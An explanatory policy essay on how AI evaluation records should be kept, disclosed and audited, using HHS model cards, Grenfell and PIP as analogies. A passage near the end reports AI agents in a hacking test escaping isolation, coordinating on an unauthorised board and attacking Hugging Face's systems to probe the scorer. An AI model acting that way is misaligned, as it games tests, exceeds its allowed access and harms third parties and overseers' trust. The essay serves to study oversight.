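Predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts, had 31 attributes covering validation, performance and monitoring plans, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that software makers did not have to offer predictive tools, but had to provide this information if they did. The regulation, quoted in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), required complete, up-to-date descriptions in plain language that a limited set of identified users could open.

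The rule applied to tools that the record-software maker supplied, so a firm selling its assistant separately could fall outside it. This gap would have affected the triage desk. ONC had proposed requiring the software to indicate clearly when information about another company's tool was unavailable, but it did not adopt that requirement, as Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2* reports. That notice would have usefully warned the hospital that the information was missing.

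In December 2025, ONC proposed removing the source attributes, which it also called AI "model cards". Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* attributes this to a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. ONC received more than 6,400 comments on the whole proposal. According to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*, the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the model card to a nutrition label.

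ONC dropped many of its other proposed cuts but went ahead with this one. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that the final rule, HTI-5, takes effect on 28 December 2026 and removes both the source attributes and the related duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules should govern the safety of algorithms.

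The first reason is serious, but ONC relied on software makers' reports about clinicians, and a nurse in the middle of a shift was not the best reader for the cards. Nonalgorithmic argues, as some commenters did, that the real readers were the hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams. A better measure of the cards' value would have been how often those teams used them. The post also points out that many of the tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, which weakens the third reason.

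The estimated saving of more than $1.5 billion covers all of HTI-5, so we can't tell from it what the cards cost. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) says that ONC may revisit AI oversight in a later rule, although it's unclear whether that would bring back any disclosure. A future duty would be easier to defend if the rule named the intended readers and if the regulator measured from the start whether they used the information.

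### Recording the failures

On 14 June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report (2024) found that the companies that made the cladding and insulation had misled the market about their fire tests. Each company had a favourable test result to show but left out different information.

Arconic made Grenfell's cladding panels, which builders could rivet flat or fold into "cassettes" that hang on rails. Grenfell used cassettes, which had done far worse than the riveted panels in a 2004 test. Arconic kept selling them without disclosing that result to customers. Celotex made most of the insulation. Its product failed a full-scale wall test in early 2014, then passed a second test in which the wall also contained fire-resistant boards. Celotex's marketing didn't mention the boards. Kingspan, whose insulation made up a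 small part of the wall, relied for years on a 2005 test of an earlier version of its product, even after the new version had done badly in tests.

A duty to list every test would have exposed Arconic's bad result and Celotex's first failure. It would not have revealed the extra boards in Celotex's second test unless it also required the full test configuration. Kingspan's customers needed to know that the product had changed and the old result no longer applied. The Inquiry also criticised the bodies that tested and certified products, so better lists alone might not have kept the materials off the tower. It recommended that manufacturers give a new regulator the full testing history of any product the regulator certifies, and that the law require manufacturers to provide, on request, all the test results behind their claims about fire performance.

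AI developers can repeat a test much more cheaply than a cladding manufacturer can burn a wall. Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of passing a safety test on each attempt, and the developer makes five independent attempts. The chance of at least one pass is:

1 − 0.8^5 = 0.672, or about 67%

With ten attempts, the chance of at least one pass is 89%. The developer could then publish a genuine pass, with its configuration and transcripts, and a reader could not tell there had been other attempts.

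The hard part of a duty to record every run is deciding what counts as a run. Engineers start many runs that crash or that they intend only as trials, and writing a full report on each would waste time. A sensible compromise is for the test software to log each run when it starts, recording the model version, the test and whether the run is exploratory or formal. Staff would have to choose that label before seeing the result. They could later add the outcome and any reason for excluding the run.

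Developers might respond to a documentation duty by testing less, because each test could produce an embarrassing record. This risk is a reason to require a minimum set of tests as well as a list of the tests run. It would also help if regulators treated failures that developers recorded and corrected more leniently than failures they hid.

### Whom the duty covers

The American frontier laws apply to developers above a computing-power threshold and reserve most duties for those with high revenue. Officials can check both thresholds fairly easily, and the companies above them can afford the work. But a small company could adapt a modest model to give emergency advice and stay well below both. Basing duties on use, as the EU does for high-risk systems, matches them more closely to the danger. The small company would then have to document its product, though, and only the model's developer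 could run the most important tests.

A third option is to attach the duty to claims, as the Grenfell Tower Inquiry recommended. Any company that told customers its model was safe for a purpose would have to keep and show the tests behind that claim. A company that made few claims would have little to document, and one that made none could avoid the duty entirely, so the rule needs a minimum requirement. A developer that allows medical use could be required either to supply its results on medical advice or to state that it has none. The triage firm would then know how much testing it needs to do itself, even if the developer had no results.

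### What triggers a new record

A rule can require a new record at fixed intervals, after a change, or when new evidence casts doubt on the old one. Fixed intervals are easy to enforce but work poorly for AI. OpenAI introduced new default models for ChatGPT in March, May and August 2026, so a record renewed every six months could skip a version.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) combines the approaches. Its imaginary developer runs light tests at each doubling of effective computing power, after each later stage of training, and before giving the model new tools or opening it to new teams. It runs full assessments roughly on the EU Code of Practice's timetable for model reports. METR presents this as an example rather than the ideal policy, but the division between light and full tests is sensible because it ensures that small changes are tested without making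 them prohibitively expensive.

Downstream companies need a different trigger. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a third party may update the underlying model outside the control of the company that built a system on it. The rule could therefore require the developer to send customers a short note about every version they might receive, even when it thinks the change is trivial. The developer would decide whether to repeat its own tests and would record its reason. The triage firm could then decide for itself whether to rerun the emergency cases.

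### Fixed fields or a general standard

The best argument for fixed fields is that readers can compare them and notice blanks. A general standard, such as the AI Act's requirement to give downstream providers a good understanding of the model, can cover dangers that nobody thought to put on a form. It is also harder to satisfy with empty phrases, at least if someone is willing to challenge them.

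The main objection to fixed fields is that AI testing is a young science, and a form written today could keep developers using outdated methods. This objection is weaker for the model version, the number of cases, the excluded runs and the known failures, which readers will still want to know in ten years. It is stronger for fields that cover how to bring out a model's abilities or find out whether it recognised the test, because the best methods may be quite different by then.

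The law could fix the first group of fields and let a technical body revise the second, perhaps every year. A developer could leave a field blank if it gave a reason, and a general duty not to omit known dangers would cover what the fields miss. Companies would still need guidance. At the briefings on Good Laboratory Practice in May 1979, about 800 people asked the speakers some 300 questions, according to FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations Management Briefings* (1979).

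### Who holds the record, and for how long

Having the developer keep the records costs the least, because it already has the files and the systems to protect them. But the developer also has the strongest motive to alter them, and its archive may disappear if it goes bankrupt. A regulator has less reason to tamper with the records, but it would have to store huge amounts of sensitive material, and a single break-in could expose several companies' secrets.

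A registry is another possibility. Lee and colleagues propose a three-part pipeline. A Builder helps developers assemble a safety case from their risk assessments and test results, and updates it as the system changes. A government body or accredited third party then uses a Validator to check whether the case is complete and the evidence authentic. A Registry stores the verified cases so that oversight bodies can compare systems and trace changes between versions.

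This would be useful to regulators who currently receive separate documents from each company. To be more useful to the hospital, the registry should also list rejected and withdrawn cases, since listing only successful ones would reproduce the problem of selective reporting, and it should let deployers look up the status of a case even if they can't read all of it. For full evaluation records, a reasonable compromise is for the developer to hold the transcripts while the registry holds a dated copy of the run list.

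The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *AI System Documentation* (2024) supports keeping documents while a system is in development and in use, and for some years afterwards. One commenter suggested three more years and another at least seven. The alternative is a fixed period from release, such as the ten years in the EU's Code of Practice. For a model that stays in use for five years, ten years from release ends at the same time as five years after last use. Most commercial models are replaced sooner, so the fixed period usually keeps their records for longer. Keeping records until the later of the two dates would be safest for patients.

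Storage cost is a weak reason for a short retention period. A million transcripts of one megabyte each would take up one terabyte, which costs a few tens of dollars a month at ordinary cloud prices. Privacy is a stronger reason, because transcripts based on real patients may contain details that the developer ought to delete. Testing with invented patients avoids much of that problem.

### Who may read what

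Layered access is the usual answer to worries about secrecy. Regulators can read more than customers, and customers can read more than the public. This suits hazardous questions and valuable testing methods, but it has several weaknesses.

The developer usually decides which material goes into which layer, so it can call an embarrassing result sensitive. A rule can limit this by requiring the developer to give a reason for each item it withholds, and by listing facts it may never withhold from customers, such as the number of emergency cases, the number of failures and the reasons for excluding runs.

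The body with full access may also keep what it learns to itself, so a hospital should not assume that it would hear about a problem just because a regulator had. In Medicare's WISeR pilot, AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In the pilot's first three months, the agency in charge sent compliance demands to four of the six AI vendors over problems that included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. The agency did not announce this, and the public found out after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records, as Nonalgorithmic recounts.

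Layered schemes tend to give the hospital little more than the public gets. To address this, someone who has read the full record could confirm that the customer version isn't misleading. The hospital's clinical safety lead could also read selected transcripts under a confidentiality agreement, much as customers read SOC 2 reports. Developers will reasonably want to limit how many people see the transcripts, but a sample of medical transcripts is much less dangerous to share than the material that justifies the strictest secrecy.

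### Withdrawing a conclusion

A developer may discover after release that a test was faulty, or that an update has changed the model's behaviour. Kingspan did not withdraw its 2005 test report until 2020. Anyone who relied on the report in the meantime had no reason to look for a correction.

A withdrawal notice should state which conclusion is being withdrawn, which versions are affected, why, and what customers should do for now. Developers may object that frequent notices would bury the important ones and that each would invite lawsuits. The rule could reduce the number of notices by requiring them only for conclusions that the developer had published or given to customers. It could reduce the legal risk by letting the developer suspend a conclusion, without admitting fault, while it investigates.

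Supply chains make notices harder to deliver. Suppose a notice must go from the developer to a hosting company, then to the triage firm, then to the hospital, and each company passes it on 90% of the time. If the three steps are independent, the notice reaches the hospital only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If the developer also posts the notice on a public feed that half of hospitals follow, about 86% of hospitals learn of it through at least one route. Adding a public feed therefore helps and takes little effort, but the hospital also needs someone whose job is to act on the notice.

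### Cost and open-weight models

Documentation duties weigh more heavily on small firms, because filling in a form takes a five-person company about as long as it takes a large one. But removing a duty shifts the work to deployers. In a hypothetical case, a developer spends 300 hours preparing a record for 500 hospitals. Without that record, if each hospital spent 20 hours trying to find out the same things, they would spend 10,000 hours in total and probably learn less.

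Commenters made a similar argument against HTI-5. They warned that the rule would move the burden from software makers to healthcare providers, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). ONC replied that customers were probably already paying for the removed features. It also assumed that developers would invest their savings rather than cut prices, so hospitals may end up doing more checking without paying less. Small firms could still have shorter forms and more time, but they shouldn't be exempt from listing failures, because a patient faces the same danger whatever the company's size.

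Open-weight models are a harder case because anyone can download and run them, so the developer has no customer list and can't force anyone to stop using an old version. The developer can still publish the evaluation record alongside the model files and maintain a feed of withdrawal notices, which model hubs and hosting companies could show to users. A firm that modifies the model would need to document its changes and repeat any tests whose results they might affect. People who keep private copies may never see a notice. The rule-maker should openly accept this gap, since developers can't contact users they don't know about.

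### A minimum duty for the triage assistant

A modest version of the duty for the hospital's assistant might look like this. The deadlines are suggestions.

| Choice | Minimum duty | Contested? |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The developer documents its medical claims, or states that it has no medical test results; the firm documents its product | Yes: general-purpose developers may say that medicine is the firm's business |
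| Trigger | A note for every version that customers may receive; new tests after a material change | Partly: who decides what is material |
| Run list | Every run, labelled before the result, with reasons for exclusions | Yes: the treatment of exploratory runs |
| Fields | Version, settings, distinct cases, repeats, scoring, failures and limits | Little |
| Customer's part | A list of conditions that the firm and hospital must maintain | Partly: suppliers may use it to shift blame |
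| Holder | The developer keeps the transcripts; a registry keeps a dated run list | Yes: who runs and pays for the registry |
| Retention | Ten years from release or five years after last supply, whichever ends later | Partly: the length, and any patient data |
| Access | The firm and hospital get counts, failures and limits; a regulator can read everything | Yes: whether the hospital may read transcripts |
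| Withdrawal | Notice within 72 hours if patients may be in danger, otherwise within 14 days | Yes: the deadlines and the threshold |

If a rule-maker could get only some of these requirements adopted, the run list and the withdrawal notice would be good ones to start with. Neither requires the developer to reveal a dangerous prompt or a valuable method, and the hospital can't produce either itself.

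Under this duty, the developer in the earlier example would list all 301 emergency runs instead of reporting 300 clean ones, and would note that it excluded one because the connection dropped. The triage firm could then ask what advice the model had given before the connection dropped, learn that it had told a stroke patient to rest, and add similar cases to its own tests. But if an engineer had deleted that run's entry before the developer shared the list, the firm would see 300 clean runs and have no reason to ask.

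## How can outsiders check a record without visiting the developer?

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants. EU law required an outside certifier, known as a notified body, to approve its quality system and designs, and PIP chose the German company TÜV Rheinland. For years TÜV Rheinland renewed PIP's certificates based on files that described an approved medical gel, while PIP filled many of its implants with a much cheaper industrial gel.

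### What the certifier missed

Verbruggen and van Leeuwen report in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* that PIP used the two gels at random, so a woman could find out which gel she had only by having her implants removed. Hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants by 2010, when French inspectors uncovered the fraud.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). PIP's staff hid the industrial gel when they learned that an audit was coming. According to TÜV Rheinland's own account, *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), PIP supplied extensive documents about the gel it claimed to use, concealed all evidence of the industrial gel, and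 was convicted of defrauding TÜV Rheinland as well as the women.

Yet PIP's own purchasing records showed that its purchases of the approved gel fell sharply from 2002 and that it bought none in 2004, although it made about 20,000 of the implants that year. PIP deleted its purchases of the industrial gel from the database but did not falsify the entries for the approved one. *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a decision of France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, reports these findings from the criminal investigation. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write that PIP also forged invoices to make its purchases of approved gel look normal. That is hard to reconcile with the court's account, which is probably more reliable because it draws on the criminal investigation.

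Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. The German courts asked the Court of Justice what EU law required of a certifier. The court ruled in Schmitt (C-219/15) that a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine the devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But it had to stay alert, and if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court left the question of when a certifier must compensate patients to national law.

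This rule has a weakness, because a certifier that reads very little will rarely find evidence that obliges it to read more. The French courts dealt with this by treating the mismatch in quantities as the evidence. TÜV Rheinland's auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department, so they should have noticed the mismatch in November 2004 and made an unannounced visit. The Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland had breached its duty, but sent the question of damages back to a lower court because the appeal court had counted implants from before the fraud began. EFE reports that in January 2026 a court in Toulon ordered final compensation for 371 women.

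TÜV Rheinland had argued that the comparison was complicated because an auditor would have had to pick out one gel among many raw materials, work out how much each type of implant needed, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. These difficulties could excuse missing a small discrepancy, but not a year with 20,000 implants and no gel. The French courts also noted that the auditors could simply have asked the supplier how much it had delivered.

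For the highest-risk devices, EU law now requires the certifier to make that comparison, checking that the quantity of approved raw material matches the quantity of finished devices. The certifier must also make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test a sample of products, under a provision quoted by the Johner Institute. The certifiers' trade association warned in July 2026, in TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, that a proposed reform would largely abolish unannounced audits. Its members earn money from audits, but PIP's habit of hiding the gel before each visit supports the case for keeping them unannounced.

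### Records made at the time

Drug regulators judge records by five qualities, known as ALCOA. A record should be attributable (it shows who did what), legible, contemporaneous (made during the work), original or a true copy, and accurate. The FDA uses this list in its 2018 guidance on data integrity for drug manufacturers.

For the simulated emergencies, such a record would show which engineer started run 212, when it began and ended, and which physician marked the answer and when. The developer would keep the original log and any spreadsheet compiled from it. A reader could then look for impossible details, such as a mark that predates the answer, forty long transcripts that one physician marked in three minutes, or a model version that did not exist on the test date.

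This check works best against carelessness, such as a team filling in missing paperwork the night before a review. It is weaker against planned fraud, because a short script can generate hundreds of plausible names and times. Accuracy matters most to a patient, but it is the one quality a reader can't judge from the record alone. For example, PIP's batch files could have been legible, dated and signed and still have described the wrong gel.

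### Traces that someone else holds

The gel comparison needed no access to PIP's secrets. It compared a claim with a material that would have been used up if the claim were true, and the supplier could have confirmed the figure independently. An outsider can check AI tests the same way, by working out what a test must have consumed and asking whoever supplied it.

Claims about computing power are the most obvious ones to check from outside. OpenAI's claim to have spent over 700,000 hours of GPU time searching for jailbreaks equals about 970 GPUs running for a month. If OpenAI rented them, the cloud company's bills should show usage on that scale. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this kind of check compute accounting. It could also reveal a large training run that the developer had not disclosed. But they warn that it is technically hard to do well,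 and that auditors with limited access will have to take claims about computing power on trust.

Compute bills are too coarse for checking the record of the triage tests. Suppose each of the 300 simulated emergencies used 5,000 tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes, at $10 per million tokens. The whole test would cost $15, which nobody would notice in a developer's accounts. Payments to people are more useful. If the developer hired outside physicians to mark the answers and they billed for 301, outsiders would have reason to ask why the record lists only 300 runs, though a physician may simply have marked one answer twice.

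The triage firm can't demand the physicians' invoices, although an auditor could. Some developers also leave few records with third parties. A company that owns its data centres and uses its own model to mark answers produces both the evaluation record and the evidence an outsider would check it against.

### Running the tests again

The firm can repeat some of the developer's tests through the public interface without asking permission. Suppose it runs 300 similar emergencies on the same version with the same settings, and the assistant fails three of them, although the developer reported no failures in 300. This looks damning but isn't. If the two sets of runs really had the same failure rate, each failure would be equally likely to fall in either set, so the chance that all three would land in the firm's set is:

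0.5^3 = 0.125, or one in eight

With six failures the chance is one in 64, and the firm would have good grounds to ask the developer to explain the difference. Even then, the cause might be a changed setting or an unannounced update rather than a false record.

Repeating a test can also expose a danger that the developer left out of its list. If the model fails one emergency in 301, as in the earlier example with the discarded run, the firm has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure in 300 runs. It would then know to test strokes more thoroughly. It wouldn't know that the developer had hidden anything, but that matters less to the patients.

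The method can't test anything the public interface doesn't offer, such as the model without its safeguards. An auditor with more access can run other checks that Brundage and colleagues propose. One is to reproduce a sample of the developer's internal tests to confirm that it ran them as described. Another is to use statistical signatures of a model's answers to confirm that customers receive the model the auditor examined.

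### Choosing a random sample

Nobody will read every transcript from a large test, so an auditor has to read a sample. Let *p* be the share of transcripts that someone has altered and *n* the number that the auditor reads. If the auditor chooses at random and would recognise an altered transcript on sight, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose the developer has altered 2% of the transcripts. Five random transcripts, the minimum that the EU Code of Practice requires in a model report, would reveal the problem about 10% of the time:

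1 − 0.98^5 = 0.096

The last column of the table is for an auditor who recognises an altered transcript only half the time, which has the same effect as halving *p*.

| Transcripts read | Chance of detection, if the auditor recognises every alteration | Chance of detection, if the auditor recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 5% |
| 100 | 87% | 63% |
| 149 | 95% | 78% |
| 299 | 99.8% | 95% |

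The second assumption is probably closer to the truth, because a transcript in which someone has replaced "lie down and rest" with "call an ambulance" may look normal. The auditor could have a better chance of catching the change by comparing each transcript with the marker's notes or by sending the same messages to the model again.

None of these figures apply if the developer draws the sample. It could pick a hundred clean transcripts, and the chance of detection would be zero. An outsider can draw a sample from a distance, but the order of the steps matters:

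1. The developer numbers every run and gives the outsider a copy of the list.
2. The outsider picks numbers at random, after the list is fixed.
3. The developer sends the full transcripts of those runs by a short deadline, so that it has little time to rewrite them.

Sampling is good at finding widespread tampering but can easily miss a single case. If the developer altered one transcript out of 300, an auditor who read 100 of them would have a one-in-three chance of drawing it. If the developer deleted a run before numbering the list, no sample would include it. The physicians' invoices could still reveal that run, which is one reason to combine the two methods.

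### Asking for records from a distance

Regulators can check records remotely if the law lets them demand specific documents. The FDA has had this power over drug manufacturers since 2012, and Congress extended it to makers of medical devices and to clinical research sites in 2022. Under section 704(a)(4) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can request any record it could examine on a visit, before an inspection or in place of one. The FDA must describe the records it wants, and the company must supply them within a reasonable time and at its own expense.

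The FDA's 2025 guidance, *Conducting Remote Regulatory Assessments*, explains how the agency uses this power alongside voluntary methods such as live video from a factory. It does not treat a remote assessment as an inspection. A company may decline a voluntary assessment, but the FDA can still send inspectors. An AI regulator that could only request records by letter would have fewer options if a developer refused or sent something implausible.

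A remote request can reveal missing documents, contradictions between documents, and a company that takes weeks to find something it should have had ready. It won't reveal work that nobody recorded, or staff who follow a different procedure from the written one. Boeing, for instance, could have supplied its written procedure for removing door plugs without revealing how often workers failed to follow it. A remote request also gives the company time to tidy its records.

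#### The proof drill

In The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, technology manager Kostakis Bouzoukas proposes a small, fairly cheap version of a record request. In a proof drill, an organisation must use records that an independent reader can check to reconstruct one recent case that an AI system influenced. He suggests a 72-hour deadline as a starting point for some kinds of work, though the deadline would depend on the risk.

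Suppose the hospital picks a patient whom the assistant rated as non-urgent last Tuesday. The triage firm would have to produce four things:

- **What happened.** The patient's messages, the assistant's advice, any change that a nurse made and the final decision, all with times.
- **The system in force.** The model version, the system prompt and the main settings on that day, with the approval for any important change.
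- **What the advice relied on.** The inputs that shaped it, such as the patient's list of medicines, and where they came from.
- **Who was responsible.** The person in charge of review, the checks that took place, how the system was performing in that period, and any changes made afterwards with the reasons for them.

The firm might fail on the second item because it never recorded which version of the model answered. Bouzoukas would treat this as a sign of a weak control that the firm must fix and retest, not as proof of wrongdoing. That seems right, since a firm that expects punishment for an honest gap has a reason to invent the missing record.

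A drill that checks one case is unlikely to find rare tampering. If 2% of records are false, it has a 2% chance of picking one. Drills are much better at finding a firm that can't reliably reconstruct its cases. If the firm could reconstruct only 60% of them, four drills a year would have about an 87% chance of exposing the problem (1 − 0.6^4). The hospital has to choose the case, or the firm will choose one that it knows it can reconstruct.

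Bouzoukas bases his argument on the experience of cybersecurity teams, whose exercises reveal weaknesses that don't show in written plans. The analogy is plausible, but his article doesn't describe trying the drill on AI records. A hospital could test whether it works with little effort by running one. The same drill would work for a developer's tests. An auditor would pick a run, such as run 212, and the developer would have three days to show how the transcript led to the score.

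### What an auditor's opinion is worth

The hospital would struggle to use most of these methods itself, but it could rely on a third-party auditor who has seen the developer's confidential records, as customers do with SOC 2 reports. How much it should rely on the auditor depends on what the auditor could see.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. They range from the lowest, where the auditor mostly takes the company's word and looks for glaring problems, to the highest, where the auditor assumes that the company may be actively trying to deceive it. Gray-box access lets the auditor see some of a system's internals, and white-box access lets it see all of them, including the model's weights (the numbers that training produces).

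| Level | Time and cost | Access | Can detect | Can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions through an API, safety filters on or off, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Gray-box access, samples of test logs, compute records, safety cases, staff interviews | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample; long-running or sophisticated fraud |
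| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, detailed logs, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several audit teams, tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections of buildings and hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

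On this scale, an auditor would need at least level 2 to have a good chance of finding out that the developer had discarded a bad run, and it would also have to sample the emergency tests. If the audit cost $1 million, 500 hospitals could split it for $2,000 each, but they would have to agree on an auditor, and the developer would have to let the auditor in.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, but thought they might become so in early and late 2027 if investment began soon. Several of them work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in demand for audits. They are still candid about what each level misses, and a purchasing team could use their list of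 these gaps to interpret any audit report.

Two of their other proposals would make audits more useful to customers. An audit's conclusion should lapse automatically when its assumptions stop holding, for instance because the developer has changed the model. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, meaning it counts the refusal against the company, as financial auditors do. Otherwise a developer could get a clean report by withholding a damaging file.

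### Audit laws in Illinois and California

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits of large developers from 1 January 2028, according to Mondaq. The auditor examines the model's risks and the measures against them. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, though the developer can presumably still pay the auditor's fee. The developer must publish a high-level summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and give the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general on request. California has so far regulated only the auditors and does not require audits.

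The Illinois law requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. These barely exist for AI, and Brundage and colleagues cite AEF-1 as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluations. Until the profession agrees on more standards, two auditors could both comply with the law while doing very different amounts of checking. The hospital should look for the level of access in the published summary before giving the summary any weight.

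California's Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 sets up a public register and makes it illegal from 1 January 2029 to sell or conduct a covered audit in the state without being on it. An audit is covered if it assesses the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law, so a hospital's private review of triage quality might not count. According to Mondaq, registered auditors must meet several conditions:

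- They may not have any interest that could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity.
- They may not evaluate their own earlier work.
- They may not assign anyone who held material responsibility for the audited matter at the developer within the past 12 months.
- They must keep audit reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

The ten-year rule puts a copy of some of the evidence outside the developer's control, so a developer that later altered or lost a transcript would risk being caught by an auditor who still had a copy. This protects only the material the auditor collected, and a level 1 auditor might collect very little.

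The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary higher tier called independent verification organisations. They must show expertise in assessing AI risks and report each year on their methods and on funding that could affect their independence. Neither law requires a developer to hire anyone, but SB 813 offers an incentive, because a court may consider an audit if someone sues over harm caused by the model.

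On 18 September, Newsom signed an executive order that brought the timetable forward. The state must publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and open the register by 1 December 2027. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that Newsom also used the order to request advice on whether to station verifiers inside frontier developers' labs and have outsiders verify the safety documents that developers must file.

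The resulting recommendations, released on 18 November, would need new legislation and deal only with catastrophic risk. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they include mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The experts behind them argue that a system of accredited auditors would make it easier to test for other harms later. That may be true, but neither state currently requires anyone to audit a test of emergency advice.

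### Who chooses and pays the auditor

PIP chose and paid its own certifier, and AI developers generally do the same. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, says evaluators tell her they have to be careful because they want developers to let them back in. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes her asking what they avoid saying as a result. Rif Saurous of METR described the same "soft pressure" at a California Senate hearing. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted.

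Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pay into a common fund for evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking developers to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest, and to give several groups the same access their own safety staff have. California's experts recommended that the state license auditors and have the power to revoke the licence of any auditor that loses its independence. They also asked the state to consider assigning auditors itself, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

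A common fund would remove the worry about fees, but an evaluator would still depend on the developer for access. Editorial control would let the evaluator publish bad news, but the developer could then decline to invite it again. Having the state assign auditors would deal with both problems best, because an auditor wouldn't lose its next job over a harsh report. But the state would need enough qualified auditors to choose from, and Brundage and colleagues point out that the pool is small and that many experts own shares in AI companies. With so few frontier developers, auditors would also find it hard to meet a limit common in other fields, that no client should provide more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees.

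Mandatory audits also have a drawback. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology argues that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment to satisfy a law, and that assessors then find it harder to get the cooperation they need for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan worries more about companies that test for show, and says that strong legal requirements can prevent this. Both could be right about different developers. Siegel-Singh's suggestion that evaluators share their work for others to judge would help in either case, because outsiders could see when an audit was minimal.

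### What METR could learn from supplied records

A 2026 incident suggests how much outsiders can learn from records that a developer hands over. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated the agents' behaviour and published a report in August with findings that nobody could have got from a test score or a system card. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

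METR was more cautious about why the agents did it. It reported that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the test's scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answers. Messages and recorded reasoning are evidence of a motive, but they don't prove it.

A reader also can't tell from a supplied archive alone whether it is complete. The 700 includes only agents that the available evidence shows took part in the attack, and METR could not have counted an agent whose messages OpenAI's systems had failed to save. Independent records would help with part of this problem. Hugging Face could check OpenAI's account of the break-in against its own server logs, but those logs wouldn't cover what the agents wrote to each other on the board.

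### What still needs someone on site

Some checks require an outsider to visit the developer or have access to its internal systems. The most important of these is checking whether the list of runs is complete. A remote reader sees only the list, but an inspector who can search the system that launches the tests may find a run missing from the list or a gap in the numbering.

Developers will also reasonably refuse to send some sensitive material, such as a set of bioweapons questions or a copy of the model's weights. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting auditors read such material at the company's offices under controlled conditions, much as companies do before a merger. An outsider who wants to know whether a developer has unreported servers also eventually has to inspect buildings and machines.

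Staff can answer questions by video, but a visitor is more likely to notice that nobody uses the official procedure, or to meet an engineer whom the company didn't put forward for interview. Visits work best unannounced. TÜV Rheinland's eight visits to PIP achieved little because PIP knew when to hide the gel, so a developer's promise of access is much less useful if the auditor has to book a date.

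Even a surprise visit can miss deleted digital records. PIP had to move containers of gel out of sight, but an engineer can delete the 301st run from both the list and the database in seconds. An inspector who arrived the next morning would find 300 runs in both places and could not detect the deletion unless the system had kept some trace of it.

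## What can cryptography prove about a record?

If an engineer deletes run 301 from both the list and the database, an outsider can still detect the deletion, provided the developer had already sent a short fingerprint of the list to someone else. Cryptography makes such fingerprints cheap to produce and extremely hard to forge. How much they prove depends on which of four claims a reader wants to check:

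- Nobody has changed the record.
- The record existed at a given time.
- The record came from this model and this test.
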